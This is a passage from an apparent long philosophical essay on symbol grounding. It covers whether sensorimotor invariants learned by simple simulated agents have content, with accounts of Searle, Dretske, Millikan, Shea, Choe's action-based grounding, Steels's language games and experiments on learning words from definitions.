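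In their framework, adding a sense or an action can split states that the agent had treated as the same, but can never merge states it had distinguished. They tested the value of combining senses in a simulated world where each place had two coordinates, x and y, that each looped back to its starting value. Vision depended on x, sound on y, and touch on x + y, all with noise. Given the correct action, a learner that used only vision predicted the next readings with an average squared error of 0.337. With both vision and sound, the error was 0.006, but it rose to 0.082 when the learner didn't know which action had occurred.

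Without noise, vision and sound were enough to determine every place, and adding touch and a fourth sense brought no further improvement. The researchers chose signals that follow simple, known rules, and they say the results show only that their theory is consistent. They also accept that in a real city, adding more senses might always bring further improvement.

Extra actions also narrow the range of interpretations that fit the invariants. Changes in pitch can have the same structure as movement along a line, but ordinary space has six independent displacements, and it would be hard to find anything in music with that structure.

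The tray agent's lights, retina and proprioceptors exist only as numbers in a computer. Nothing in the computer slides around, but the program has the structure of a plane because Terekhov and O'Regan wrote it that way. A programmer could reproduce more of the structure of physical space in a more detailed simulation. Adding senses and actions can therefore rule out worlds with a different structure, but it can't distinguish between two worlds with the same structure.

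### Space as whatever plays the role of space

Perhaps there is nothing more to distinguish. Chalmers argues in *Finding Space in a Nonspatial World* that our most useful concept of space picks out whatever plays a certain role in physical laws and in producing spatial experience. He compares space to colour. We may start out thinking that redness is a simple quality spread over an apple's surface. Science finds only complicated properties that reflect light, but most people still call the apple red because those properties do what we expect redness to do.

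Physics gives Chalmers a reason to treat space in the same way. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the fundamental description of the world uses about three dimensions for every particle, so a world of a hundred particles would have about three hundred. Three-dimensional space would then be real but not fundamental. Chalmers thinks that we also have a concept of space as a basic container for everything, but that nothing in the world matches it.

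This account avoids Newman's objection because the role is partly causal. A random collection of objects has the structure of space under some relation, but it doesn't produce anyone's spatial experience. The account also explains how the two agents can be alike but represent different things. Each has a concept of whatever supports its displacements, which is position for one and pitch for the other, much as two people who say "here" can mean different places.

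The role that position plays for the agent on a line is a small part of the role that space plays for us. In our world, two solid bodies can't be in the same place at once, and a body has to pass through the places in between to get from one place to another. Neither constraint applies to musical notes, since two instruments can play the same pitch and a pianist can jump from one key to another. Neither applies to the simulated lights, since they can overlap and the scene jumps from one position to the next. If a concept of space requires expecting bodies to exclude each other and move continuously, the agent on a line does not have one, even though what it senses is in space.

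## Whether learned invariants are about anything

The examples of the agent on a line and the agent among notes raised the question of which quantity an agent's states are about. A sceptic can ask whether they are about anything at all. A tree's rings vary with past rainfall, but nobody thinks the tree has beliefs about the weather. A table of muscle signals may likewise vary with something without being about it.

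To have content, a state must be about something, and something must make it correct or mistaken. The argument that the agents' states have content rests on four premises:

1. The states vary lawfully with displacements and objects.
2. Nobody supplied an interpretation of them.
3. They guide the agent's predictions and actions.
4. Any state that meets these three conditions has content for the agent.

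If all four are true, Harnad's problem has a solution for some internal states, though not yet for words.

### How well the agents meet the conditions

The experiments support premise 1 well. When a circle and a star made the same move, Terekhov and O'Regan's tray agent usually found matching functions. Le Hir and colleagues' groups corresponded to the bodies in their simulation.

Premise 2 is true of some agents and only partly true of others. In *From Unknown Sensors and Actuators to Actions Grounded in Sensorimotor Perceptions*, Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani describe a real robot that learned a model of its own sensors and motors with no innate knowledge of what kinds of signal they carried. It relied on general features of its world, such as that movements mostly change the readings smoothly. A bias like that doesn't interpret the signals for the robot. But the tray agent also used a tolerance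 to decide whether a scene had changed, and its researchers set that tolerance using the true distortions, which the agent could not see.

Premise 3 is the least secure. Modayil and Kuipers' robot used its model of a recycling bin to push the bin across a room, and Ivashkov and colleagues' models used their codes to plan. But the tray agent's verdicts only went into the researchers' results and didn't affect what the agent did next. Le Hir and colleagues' agent didn't use its groups either, since its predictions came from the table of transitions. If the tray agent were improved so that it used its functions to follow things with its retina, it would meet the first three conditions reasonably well, and the argument would then depend on premise 4.

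### Searle's robot

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) gives an apparent counterexample. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to choose which characters to pass out, going only by the characters' shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

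According to the robot reply, the room doesn't understand because it has no contact with the world, and the same program would understand if it controlled a robot that could see and move. Searle answered that this reply abandons the view he was attacking, because it adds something to the program. He then put the man inside the robot. Some of the characters the man receives come from a camera, and some he sends out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and goes on following rules. In Müller's account of the argument, the sensors supply "just more Chinese".

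The man could also do the tray agent's work. He would receive nine brightness readings and eight muscle signals at a time. He would then search a stack of tables for the one that best matched two scans and send out its number, without knowing that some lights had moved.

Müller objects that the man is only one part of the system, so his ignorance of Chinese does not show that the whole system understands nothing. Searle had answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics reply that a system can run in someone's head without that person sharing its knowledge. Jerry Fodor made a different objection in a commentary published with Searle's article. He accepted that symbols need the right causal links to the world, but said that a link passing through a man in a robot's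 head is not one of them.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes Searle's topic, which is understanding, from Harnad's, which is how a system's symbols can have meaning whether or not the system understands anything. In the example, the man's ignorance shows that he does not understand the tables, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a table is about a displacement. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges do not understand edges, yet neuroscientists commonly treat them as representing edges.

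Searle's robot therefore does not refute premise 4, but it does show that the premise needs an argument, because sensors, motors and rules are not obviously enough for meaning. Philosophers have tried to provide that argument with theories of what gives a state its content.

### A stretched circle

A theory of what learned invariants are about has to explain how a state can be wrong. Smoke varies lawfully with fire, but smoke without fire would not misrepresent anything.

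Suppose a circle of lights is 10 units wide. While the tray agent's body stays in place, the circle stretches to 10.4 units, with its left edge fixed. No displacement would produce exactly this change, but a shift of 0.2 units to the right would put each edge within 0.2 units of where it now is. If the agent tolerates errors of up to 0.3 units, it accepts the function for a shift of 0.2 units and treats the stretched circle as a moved one.

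An observer who saw the circle stretch would say the agent had made a mistake, but the theories differ on whether the observer would be right.

### Content as information

Fred Dretske based a theory of content on information in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). By his definition, a signal carries the information that something is the case only if it makes that certain. The function for a shift of 0.2 doesn't make it certain that the circle moved, because a slight stretch produces the same function. It carries only the information that the circle moved or stretched slightly, which is true. Any other possible cause of the state would be added to this disjunction, so the state could never be wrong, which philosophers call the disjunction problem.

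Dretske's solution was to fix a state's content by the information it carries while the agent is learning. If something different triggers the state later, the state keeps its old content and misrepresents what triggered it. Terekhov and O'Regan showed the tray agent only rigid displacements during learning, so its functions carried information about displacements. On Dretske's account, the agent therefore misrepresents the later stretch as a displacement, which is the expected result.

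However, the verdict depends on which scenes the researchers chose. If they had included slight stretches, the agent would have grouped them under the same functions, and the functions would have meant "moved or stretched slightly" from the start. Researchers who determine what a state means by choosing which scenes to leave out come close to supplying an interpretation, which premise 2 rules out. Fodor's more general objection was that a stretch would also have triggered the state during learning if one had occurred, so even then the state did not guarantee a displacement.

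A proto-object does worse by Dretske's strict definition. Suppose a body in Le Hir and colleagues' simulation is a square 6 pixels wide. The agent's 3-by-3 window has 324 possible positions on the grid and lies wholly inside the body in 16 of them. Suppose also that those 16 views belong to 16 different sensory states out of the 250, and that all states are about equally common in the random background. Then roughly 6% of the other 308 positions, or about 20, will also produce one of the body's states by chance. An agent in one of these states is therefore slightly more likely to be looking at something else than at the body.

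The pattern of transitions among the states varies reliably with the body, but it spans many glimpses, and no single signal carries it. The agent can make a wrong prediction when a patch of background happens to look like part of a body, but Dretske's definition does not count this as misrepresentation, because the glimpse never carried the information that a body was there.

### Content as function

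Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping it. A heart that stops still has this function but is failing to perform it. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan used the same idea to explain how a mental state can be wrong.

She determines the state's content by looking at its consumer, the part of the system that uses the state. The content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to succeed in the past. For example, one state in a frog's brain makes its tongue snap at small dark moving things. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food, so the state means that there is food in front of the frog. The state is false when a lead pellet triggers it.

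Terekhov and O'Regan's original tray agent has no consumer for its functions, so on this theory the functions have no content. In the improved agent, the consumer is the routine that moves the retina, and it succeeds when the earlier readings return. After the circle stretches, moving the retina 0.2 units to the right restores the readings to within the agent's tolerance. The function's content was something like "this movement will bring the readings back", so the agent has made no mistake.

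Suppose the agent also has a gripper that uses the same functions to reach for individual lights and must come within 0.1 units to succeed. The light at the circle's right edge was at 10 and is now at 10.4. The agent reaches for 10.2 and misses. If the agent has kept its functions because they led to successful reaches in the past, this time the function is wrong about where the light is. The stretch and the chosen function are the same as before, and only the use is different.

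The theory also requires a history in which states were kept because they worked. The tray agent doesn't meet this requirement, because it stored every function it found during learning. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's prediction network is a better candidate, because its training adjusted the codes whenever they led to a wrong prediction. But it is unclear what the training was selecting for. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this question about language models. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next word, from any ultimate function it performs by doing so, such as keeping track of some part of the world.

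Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the distinction with Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves from transcripts of Othello games. Researchers found that the network kept an internal record of which player held each square. When they altered the record for one square, the predicted moves changed to match. Keeping track of the board had evidently helped the network predict moves, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that its internal states acquired the function of representing the board.

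The same reasoning distinguishes two versions of Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's network that predicted equally well. Tracking displacement helped only the network whose room sometimes shifted, since the other could rely on memory. On a functional theory, there is therefore good reason to think that the codes of the network in the shifting room are about displacements, while the other network's codes may only have the function of retrieving stored readings.

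On this theory, Modayil and Kuipers' robot has a better claim to represent proto-objects than Le Hir and colleagues' agent, because nothing in that agent uses the groups it forms. The robot used its model of the bin to guide its pushes. If someone bolted the bin to the floor, the next push would fail, and the model would be wrong about what pushing does.

The appeal to history implies that two otherwise identical agents can differ in whether their states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network that happens to have the same connection strengths as a trained one, and they accept that its states would have no content until it had undergone some training. Similarly, an untrained duplicate of the agent with the gripper would miss the same light by the same 0.2 units, but only the original would be making a mistake. This is hard to accept if the content is supposed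 to exist for the agent, because the difference affects nothing that either agent can do or detect. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that without a history of selection, nothing objective makes one outcome a success and another a failure.

Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that philosophers developed theories of this kind for biological systems, and that the best theory for artificial networks may be substantially different. One difference is that a frog that keeps snapping at pellets starves, while the only consequence for a simulated agent whose predictions fail is that a program changes some numbers.

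### Content as structure

A street map is about a city partly because the arrangement of marks on the paper matches the arrangement of streets. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), argues that some internal states get their content in a similar way. In a rat's brain, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and the rat can use these connections to plan a route. For Shea, such a correspondence gives internal states content only if the relations among those states affect the system's processing and the matching relations in the world help explain how the system succeeds at its tasks.

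The requirement of use matters because, as Newman showed, matching structure is easy to find. In *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, Eichholtz (2023) criticises a proposal to ground a language model's words by matching the layout of its codes to that of a vision model's codes. By Shea's standard, such a match alone would not be enough. The agent among notes has the same structure as the agent on a line, but pitch explains the first agent's successes and position explains the second's.

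Displacement functions suit this theory well because the tray agent can compose them in the same way that displacements combine. This lets the agent catch a mistake that it could not detect from a single function.

Suppose that the circle stretches by 0.4 units ten times, always with its left edge fixed. Each time, the agent accepts a shift of 0.2 units. Composing the ten functions gives a shift of 2 units. But the circle is now 14 units wide, and if the agent compares its first scan directly with its last, even the best match, a shift of 2 units, leaves both edges 2 units out of place. That is far beyond the agent's tolerance, so it concludes that the scene itself has changed. This conflicts with the composed result, and the agent can detect the conflict without an outside observer.

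Terekhov and O'Regan's agent could make both calculations, since one of their tests compared a composed route with a direct one, but it had no procedure for responding when the two conflicted. An agent that lowered its tolerance after such a conflict, or reclassified the ten changes, would be treating its earlier judgments as mistakes. This is the best argument that, from the agent's own point of view, the functions are about displacements, but it depends on a procedure that Terekhov and O'Regan did not add.

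A proto-object can also work like a map, since its transitions match the arrangement of patches on the body. If a piece of the body broke off, an agent relying on those transitions would make wrong predictions. When two bodies are identical, though, the proto-object fits both equally well, so it can misrepresent how they are built but not which of them the agent is looking at.

### Actions that leave a state unchanged

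Yoonsuck Choe, a computer scientist, proposed that an agent could discover the meaning of its states by acting. *Action-Based Autonomous Grounding* (Choe, 2011) introduces the problem with a black screen on which a green disc appears in one of four places. Each disc marks the activity of a cell that responds to lines at a particular angle, but nobody could guess this from the screen. An outside observer who sees both the lines and the discs can match them, but the next stage of the brain receives only the cells' activity.

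Choe, Yang and Eng (2007), in *Autonomous Learning of the Semantics of Internal Sensory States*, tested the proposal on an agent that viewed a large picture through a window of 31 by 31 pixels. Four filters responded to lines at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, and the agent's state s was the number of the filter with the strongest response. At each step it had to shift its gaze by 7 pixels in one of eight directions. Its reward was

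ρ = r_t · r_t+1

where r is the list of the four filters' responses, scaled to a standard length. The reward is 1 if the responses stay the same and −1 if they reverse. The agent could not earn it by keeping still, because it had to move every time.

The agent kept a table with a number R(s, a) for each state-action pair. After each step it added 0.002 × ρ to the entry it had just used, then rescaled that state's entries to sum to 1. On a diagonal line, moving along the line leaves the responses unchanged and moving across it usually changes them, so the two directions along the line gradually came to dominate that state's entries.

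After 200,000 steps on a drawing of crossing straight lines, the table paired each state with the two directions parallel to its line. Choe and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs with eight filters and sixteen directions. The pairings were mostly right, but the rewards were lower because natural edges are shorter and more curved. A camera that turned to look around an office with a house plant gave similar results.

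Choe and colleagues conclude that the content of the state is the action. The state's constancy is only the criterion the agent uses to find that action.

A researcher who reads in the table that state 2 goes with actions 2 and 6 can tell that state 2 stands for a diagonal line, but only by knowing that those actions move the gaze diagonally. If someone rewired the motors so that action 2 moved the gaze sideways, the agent would learn a different table and follow lines just as well. Nothing in either table shows the agent that the movement is diagonal. In the slides *Learning What the Internal State Means, Through Action*, Choe separates the question of how scientists can understand a pattern of brain activity from the question of how the brain itself can. The table answers the first question more fully than the second.

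Choe and colleagues anticipate the objection that they assume the agent already knows what its actions are. They reply that the agent only has to be able to perform them. This is reasonable, because a movement has its effects whether or not the agent can describe it. But the reply only supports the claim that the state means something like "moving this way keeps things the same", not "there is a line at 45 degrees".

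That modest content can be wrong. If the picture stretches sideways by 50%, a line at 45 degrees flattens to about 34 degrees, which is still closer to 45 than to any of the other three angles. The agent therefore treats the stretched line as the original and moves diagonally. Each step takes its gaze about 1.4 pixels off the line, until the responses change and the reward falls. Unlike the tray agent, this agent has a reward signal that falls when it fails, although the researchers chose what to reward.

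The method does not work for every kind of state. Choe and colleagues point out that no movement shares a distinguishing property with a particular smell or colour, so an agent could not learn which smell or colour a state represents by keeping that state constant.

### Whether reference needs sensing and movement

Choe's table connects a sensory state to a motor command. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such connections cannot solve the grounding problem by themselves. They distinguish five things that people call grounding.

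| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and what it is about | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations | A stored image of a dog |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Different speakers' uses of a word | Agreeing which animals to call dogs |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | A database entry on dogs |

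Only referential grounding connects representations directly to the world. The other kinds of grounding connect representations to further representations, or depend on speakers whose words already have meanings. Harnad's solution grounds symbols in icons and categories, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what connects those to actual horses. If the answer is that icons resemble horses, then the resemblance provides the grounding, and symbols only inherit it through their link to icons. They make a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist in their role in reasoning.

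*The Vector Grounding Problem*, in its final 2026 version, sets two conditions for referential grounding, neither of which mentions a body or sense organs. A state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière give SayCan as an example of a system with a body but no new grounding. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps and a separate controller makes a robot carry them out. The success or failure of the robot's movements never changes the language model, so attaching the robot gives the model's states no new function and nothing new to refer to. Images are not sufficient either. CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, succeeds when it finds the right pairs, and it is doubtful whether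 this selects for anything beyond matching.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use language models trained only on text to argue that a system doesn't need a body for its internal states to be about the world. People wrote the text in response to the world, so a model can get information about the world from it indirectly, much as most people know about uranium from what others have told them. Developers then train many models to give answers that human judges prefer, partly for their accuracy. Internal states that help a model give accurate answers survive this training because of how they relate to the facts. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that predicting text alone may be enough in limited domains, as it was for Othello-GPT.

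The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a fairly minor stage of training made the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since models are already impressive before that stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is different from having content, and that some very simple organisms have states with content. The tray agent illustrates their point, because adding a gripper would hardly change its abilities but would give its functions a new way to be wrong.

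The argument that a body is not sufficient is stronger than the argument that it isn't necessary. It explains why premise 3 requires states that guide action, not just a machine with sensors and motors. The claim that a body isn't necessary depends on accepting human judgements of accuracy as a source of function, which the zero semantical commitment condition would rule out. A naive agent that learns by predicting doesn't need such judgements.

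In a post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out newer robot models that learn from images, language, the robot's bodily states and records of its actions. Training keeps at least some of these models' states because they help the robot act successfully. The naive agents that plan or push things are small systems of the same kind, but without language.

### Success for whom

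The roboticist Luc Steels, whose robots develop shared words by playing language games, claimed in the title of a 2008 paper that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. Müller disagrees. He questions whether the robots' "communicative success" counts as success for the robots themselves, since the programmers defined that aim and chose settings that would achieve it. In his view, the robots model part of what language does, but a model of a process doesn't produce what the real process does.

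Whether this comparison is fair depends on whether meaning is more like milk, which a simulated cow does not produce, or addition, which a simulated calculator does perform. The functional theories hold that a state's content is determined by what the state does and why the system has it. If they are right, a system that reproduced all of this would have content, not just a model of it.

Müller thinks that people disagree about the grounding problem partly because they are working on different problems. He lists five:

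- how to obtain the grounded symbols that thought needs to begin with, if thinking is computation over symbols
- how a system with no goals could produce meaningful symbols
- which settings make a machine link words to types of object correctly
- how a species could develop meaning over generations
- how to make a system with meaning out of a rule-following device with sensors and motors

He believes that only the last two have solutions, and that philosophers will not be the ones to find them. The naive agents are relevant mainly to the last. They do not resolve the first, because their internal states need not be symbols.

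His question about success also applies to an agent that predicts. The researchers chose the quantity its training reduces, but a failed prediction changes the agent's later behaviour, so the failure matters to how the agent works as well as to observers. But many devices meet that standard. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, pointed out that engineers also select the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller because those states guide successful behaviour.

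Suppose a thermostat tunes itself. Its metal strip bends as the room cools. The device switches on the heating at different degrees of bend and keeps whichever setting holds the room's temperature steadiest. Nobody programs in what the bend means. The bend varies lawfully with temperature and guides what the device does, so by premise 4 the bend has content for the thermostat.

It seems better to accept that the thermostat has a state with very poor content than to treat this as a refutation of premise 4, because the functional theories offer no principled way to grant content to a frog's brain state and deny it to the thermostat's. The bend has a single use and combines with nothing, whereas the tray agent's functions combine into new ones, apply to shapes the agent has never seen, and can conflict in ways that expose a mistake. But premise 4 then supports much less than it seemed to, because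 a state can have content and still fall well short of being a concept.

### Content and consciousness

Some of the resistance to premise 4 comes from the ambiguity of "for the agent". "Content for the agent" can mean content that does not depend on anyone else's interpretation, or content that the agent is aware of. The theories of Dretske, Millikan and Shea concern only the first kind.

Müller adapts a distinction from Chalmers to divide grounding into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce the role of meaning in behaviour. The hard problem is to explain how physical processes give rise to meaning at all. Müller thinks the hard problem involves the experience of understanding, and therefore the problem of consciousness. He recommends working on the easy problem.

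Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that whether a state has content depends on its causes and history, and that a system can have states with content even if it experiences and understands nothing. They would therefore reject the view that everything beyond behaviour belongs with consciousness. The case of the patient D.F. suggests something similar about people. She could not report the angle of a slot, but the vision that guided her card into it could have got that angle wrong.

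The two questions therefore need different evidence. We can find out whether the tray agent with a gripper is mistaken about the stretched circle by examining what it uses its functions for, how it acquired them and what happens when they fail. This evidence would not show whether the agent experiences anything when it reaches for the light and misses.

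## From grounded concepts to words

Even if the tray agent with a gripper represents displacements, its functions are not words. A word is an arbitrary label for a thing. It combines with other words into statements that can be true or false, and people can use it when the thing is absent.

Naming a proto-object is easier than forming one. Once the agent has formed it, a program could attach a label such as "17". Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, calls adding an arbitrary name to a category that a learner already has "a relatively trivial further step", which animals without language can also take.

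Combining concepts is harder. The tray agent can compose its functions, but composing two displacements only produces another displacement. Someone who says "two steps right, then one step up" describes a movement without claiming that anything moved. To represent that the square moved two steps right, an agent would have to join a function to a proto-object. Terekhov and O'Regan's agent has no proto-objects, and Le Hir and colleagues' agent has no displacement functions. The agent would also need a way to represent that the square did not move.

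The other gap is that people can use a word when the thing it refers to is absent. Someone can ask for a bottle because there isn't one in the room, whereas Le Hir and colleagues' agent stops using a proto-object once its window leaves the body.

### A guessing game about colours

The roboticist Luc Steels wanted robots to develop their own categories and words. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) points out that in the early 1970s a robot called Shakey could already follow commands about rooms and pyramids. But Shakey's designers had decided what "big" and "pyramid" meant and programmed those meanings in. Steels thinks that robots trained on examples chosen by people have the same defect.

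His alternative is the language game, a routine exchange between two robots with a shared goal. In one version, two robots walk up to a table of colour samples. One, chosen at random, becomes the speaker and picks a sample. It looks for a colour category that fits this sample and none of the others. Each category is a region around a typical colour, and if no region separates the sample from the rest, the robot creates a new one. It then says its word for the category, inventing one such as "wabado" if it has none. The hearer finds the sample that fits its own category for that word and points to it. The round succeeds if this is the sample the speaker picked.

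Each robot then adjusts its vocabulary. After a success, it strengthens the link it used between word and category and weakens competing links. After a failure, it weakens the link it used. Suppose a robot has two words for reddish colours, each with a score of 0.5, and each success adds 0.1 to the score of the word used and subtracts 0.1 from the other. After three successes with "wabado", the scores are 0.8 and 0.2. The robot now prefers "wabado", so other robots hear it more often and are more likely to adopt it.

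A population of 20 agents settled on a shared vocabulary this way and reached what Steels calls "almost total success". Communication also made their colour categories more alike, because the agents kept score of how well each category worked in the games. Agents that only sorted colours, without naming them for one another, sorted successfully but developed more varied categories.

Müller doubted that the robots deserved credit for this success. Harnad objects to the task itself, because the robots only have to tell a sample apart from the others on the table, whereas categorising means judging what kind of thing something is when it appears alone. This is a little unfair, since the robots keep their categories from one game to the next. It is harder to answer his objection that the robots don't need words, since both can see all the samples and the speaker could point. Harnad thinks language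 evolved because it lets people learn about kinds of things from descriptions, such as which mushrooms are poisonous, without trial and error. Colours are a poor test of this, because few people could describe a colour well enough to replace its name.

### Learning a word from its definition

In grounding transfer, a new word gets its grounding from the words that define it, as in Harnad's example of a zebra defined as a horse with stripes. Cangelosi and Riga (2006), in *An Embodied Model for Sensorimotor Grounding and Grounding Transfer*, tried this with actions. They simulated two robots, each with wheels and two arms. One demonstrated eight basic actions, such as closing the left arm or moving forward, while the other imitated them and learned their names.

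The imitator then received definitions instead of demonstrations. One of them was

GRAB is CLOSE_LEFT_ARM and CLOSE_RIGHT_ARM

To learn from it, the imitator's neural network first took CLOSE_LEFT_ARM as its input and stored the forces it would have sent to the joints, without moving. It then took GRAB as its input and adjusted its connections so that GRAB would produce those forces. It did the same with CLOSE_RIGHT_ARM. Once it had learned GRAB, it could use it to learn another word:

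CARRY is GRAB and MOVE_FORWARD

The imitator learned five words from basic actions and three more that built on these. In all ten runs, it performed all sixteen actions correctly when it heard their names, although its arms followed the intended path less closely for the words furthest from the basic actions.

The robot had never seen anyone grab or carry anything, so it had learned to do something new from words alone. However, the designers had helped by programming the demonstrator by hand and giving the imitator direct access to the demonstrator's joint angles. They also divided the imitator's network into separate groups for different parts of the body, so that it could combine actions. Philipona and colleagues' simulated rat, which discovered how to move its head rigidly, suggests that an agent could find some basic actions without a demonstrator, although someone would still have to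 name them.

The robot's way of combining words is also limited. It merges two actions into one, and the program discards "is" and "and" before the network receives the definition. Merging "dog", "man" and "bite" would give the same result whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog. Cangelosi and Riga accept that their robots lack full compositional abilities.

### How many words need direct grounding

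Using four English dictionaries, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues estimated that a learner could ground as few as about 1% of a dictionary's words without definitions and then learn the rest from definitions.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 1,396 |

More exactly, the sets contain between 1.3% and 1.5% of the words analysed. Even after several days of computation, the figures for the two larger dictionaries are close to the minimum but may still be above it. *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (Harnad, 2025) estimates that as few as 1,000 words might be enough.

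These numbers far exceed what the naive agents can manage, since Le Hir and colleagues' agent could distinguish at most four bodies. The calculation also doesn't require the words in a set to name things that anyone can see or touch. Between 51% and 84% of the words in the sets came from the dictionary's core, a large group in which every word helps to define every other, directly or through a chain of definitions. Core words are common and children learn them early, but on average they are less concrete than the words in the smaller loops around the core. The core words that appeared in the smallest sets were even less concrete.

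A learner could choose a larger set with more concrete words. But if every word in a loop is abstract, the learner still has to acquire one of them without a definition, however many concrete words it knows.

The order in which dictionary definitions introduce words is a poor guide to which concepts an agent should learn first. In a small example from *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), a reader who knows the basic words can first work out "color" and "eatable", then "fruit", "red" and "yellow", and only then "apple", "banana" and "tomato". A child or a robot would probably recognise apples long before it had a general concept of colour.

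### Names for what a vision model already separates

*Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) tested how easily an agent can name things once it can see them. It used DINOv2, a vision model already trained on a large collection of images, to convert each picture into a code. The model did not change during the experiment. For each word, a simple learner averaged the codes of a few example pictures. It then gave each new picture the word whose average was most similar to that picture's code. The words came from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", so they described nothing in the pictures.

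With five examples of each of three words, the learner named 59 of 60 new pictures correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing. It might have been labelling groups that the vision model had already separated, so Vera also taught words that each covered two categories.

| What each word covered | Naming accuracy |
|---|---|
| One category | 94% |
| Two categories with similar codes | 85% |
| Two moderately different categories | 65% |
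| Two very different categories | 53% |

A learner that stored every example did no better than the one that averaged them. This suggests that averaging did not cause the poor result, even though the average of two very different groups may resemble neither.

A follow-up test with 100 pairs of categories separated visual similarity from similarity of meaning. Accuracy was 88% for pairs with similar codes but unrelated meanings, and 82% for pairs with related meanings but dissimilar codes. After Vera controlled for visual similarity, relatedness of meaning did not help predict accuracy.

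Vera also trained several learners, each on different examples, and had them name the same pictures. When they received feedback about which words the group had agreed on, they were unanimous on 98% of the pictures. Without feedback they were still unanimous on 93%, because they all used the same vision model. Steels's robots started without any colour categories, so talking to one another made much more difference.

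Vera states that the learners do not acquire perception from scratch, learn no grammar and take no physical action. The experiment therefore starts with a system that already separates things of different kinds, which is roughly the point the naive agents would have to reach through learning. Its results support Harnad's view that naming is the easy step, but only for categories whose members look alike to the learner.

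### Actions, events and numbers

People have words for more than objects and places. In *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* (2020), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors argues that invariants can explain some of these other things too. He takes places, objects and actions to be the primary categories of human perception, each with its own invariances. The passenger seat of a moving car stays the same place whoever sits in it, because its position relative to the car does not change, and an object stays the same object wherever someone puts it.

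His account of objects also covers cats, which Laflaquière and Hemion's definition could not handle because the distances between a cat's parts change. Gärdenfors points out that the distances within each part hardly change, and neither do the points where the parts join. An upper leg keeps its length and stays attached to the body at the same point. Dough has no fixed parts, but its shape changes continuously and it holds together when pulled. Clouds and flames are borderline objects because they don't hold together in this way. Sand and water have no constant shape or size, and English speakers don't normally count them, so they say "two stones" but not "two sands".

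Actions require a different sort of invariant. The tray agent partly captures them, because it uses the same function whether a circle or a star has moved. But the function describes only where something ended up. Pushing a box and carrying it can produce the same displacement, so an agent would have to represent forces or the course of a movement to tell them apart.

Gärdenfors analyses events as combinations of the primary categories. For example, someone pushing a trolley into a kitchen combines two objects, an action and a place. The structure of such an event is close to that of a simple sentence, so an agent that could represent events would have much of what it needs to combine words. It would also have to represent the role each thing plays, to distinguish the person who pushes from the trolley that is pushed.

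Gärdenfors considers numbers only briefly, as another possible primary category. Numbers have an invariant, since the count of three cups stays the same when someone rearranges them or replaces each with a spoon. But an agent can't count things it can't tell apart as individuals. Le Hir and colleagues' agent treated two identical bodies as one proto-object, so it would count two identical cups as one.

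### Words such as "justice"

Returning a lost wallet, sentencing a thief and dividing a cake equally can all be just, but they don't look alike or share any movements. The same movement can also be a different act in a different situation, as taking a bag out of someone's hands may be theft or help. A learner that relied on perceptual similarity would probably do badly with "justice", as Vera's learners did with words that covered very different pictures.

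Steels accepts that perception will never ground some words, and gives "serendipity" and "holy water" as examples. Water is holy because of something a priest did, so nobody could distinguish it from other water by looking at it, drinking it or pouring it.

Harnad answers that people learn such words from definitions. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues give the example of "Schadenfreude", glee at another's misfortune. Someone who knows the defining words needs no further experience to understand it. "Justice" is harder to learn this way. If it means that people get what they are due, the learner has to know what "due" means, and a definition of "due" is likely to mention fairness or desert, which lead back to justice. These words seem to form one of the abstract loops that a learner can't enter through concrete words.

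Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think people can learn some abstract words directly, from examples. A teacher can explain "glee" by pointing to people who look and act gleeful and have reason to be. This works because the learner can tell what other people are feeling and has had similar feelings. Perhaps a child learns "fair" in a similar way, from resentment at getting a smaller slice of cake and from what adults say about it. A naive agent has no such feelings, and usually has no other agents to observe.

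Such learning would still involve feedback, but from other people. When the tray agent tries to cancel a change, its own readings show whether it has succeeded, whatever anyone thinks. If a child calls an unequal division fair, other people correct the child, and they may disagree among themselves. Harnad also allows that a culture partly determines what counts as a mistake for some categories. A theory of how an agent learns invariants from its sensors and motors explains little about words like "fair".

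### Scene words and spoken words in a language model

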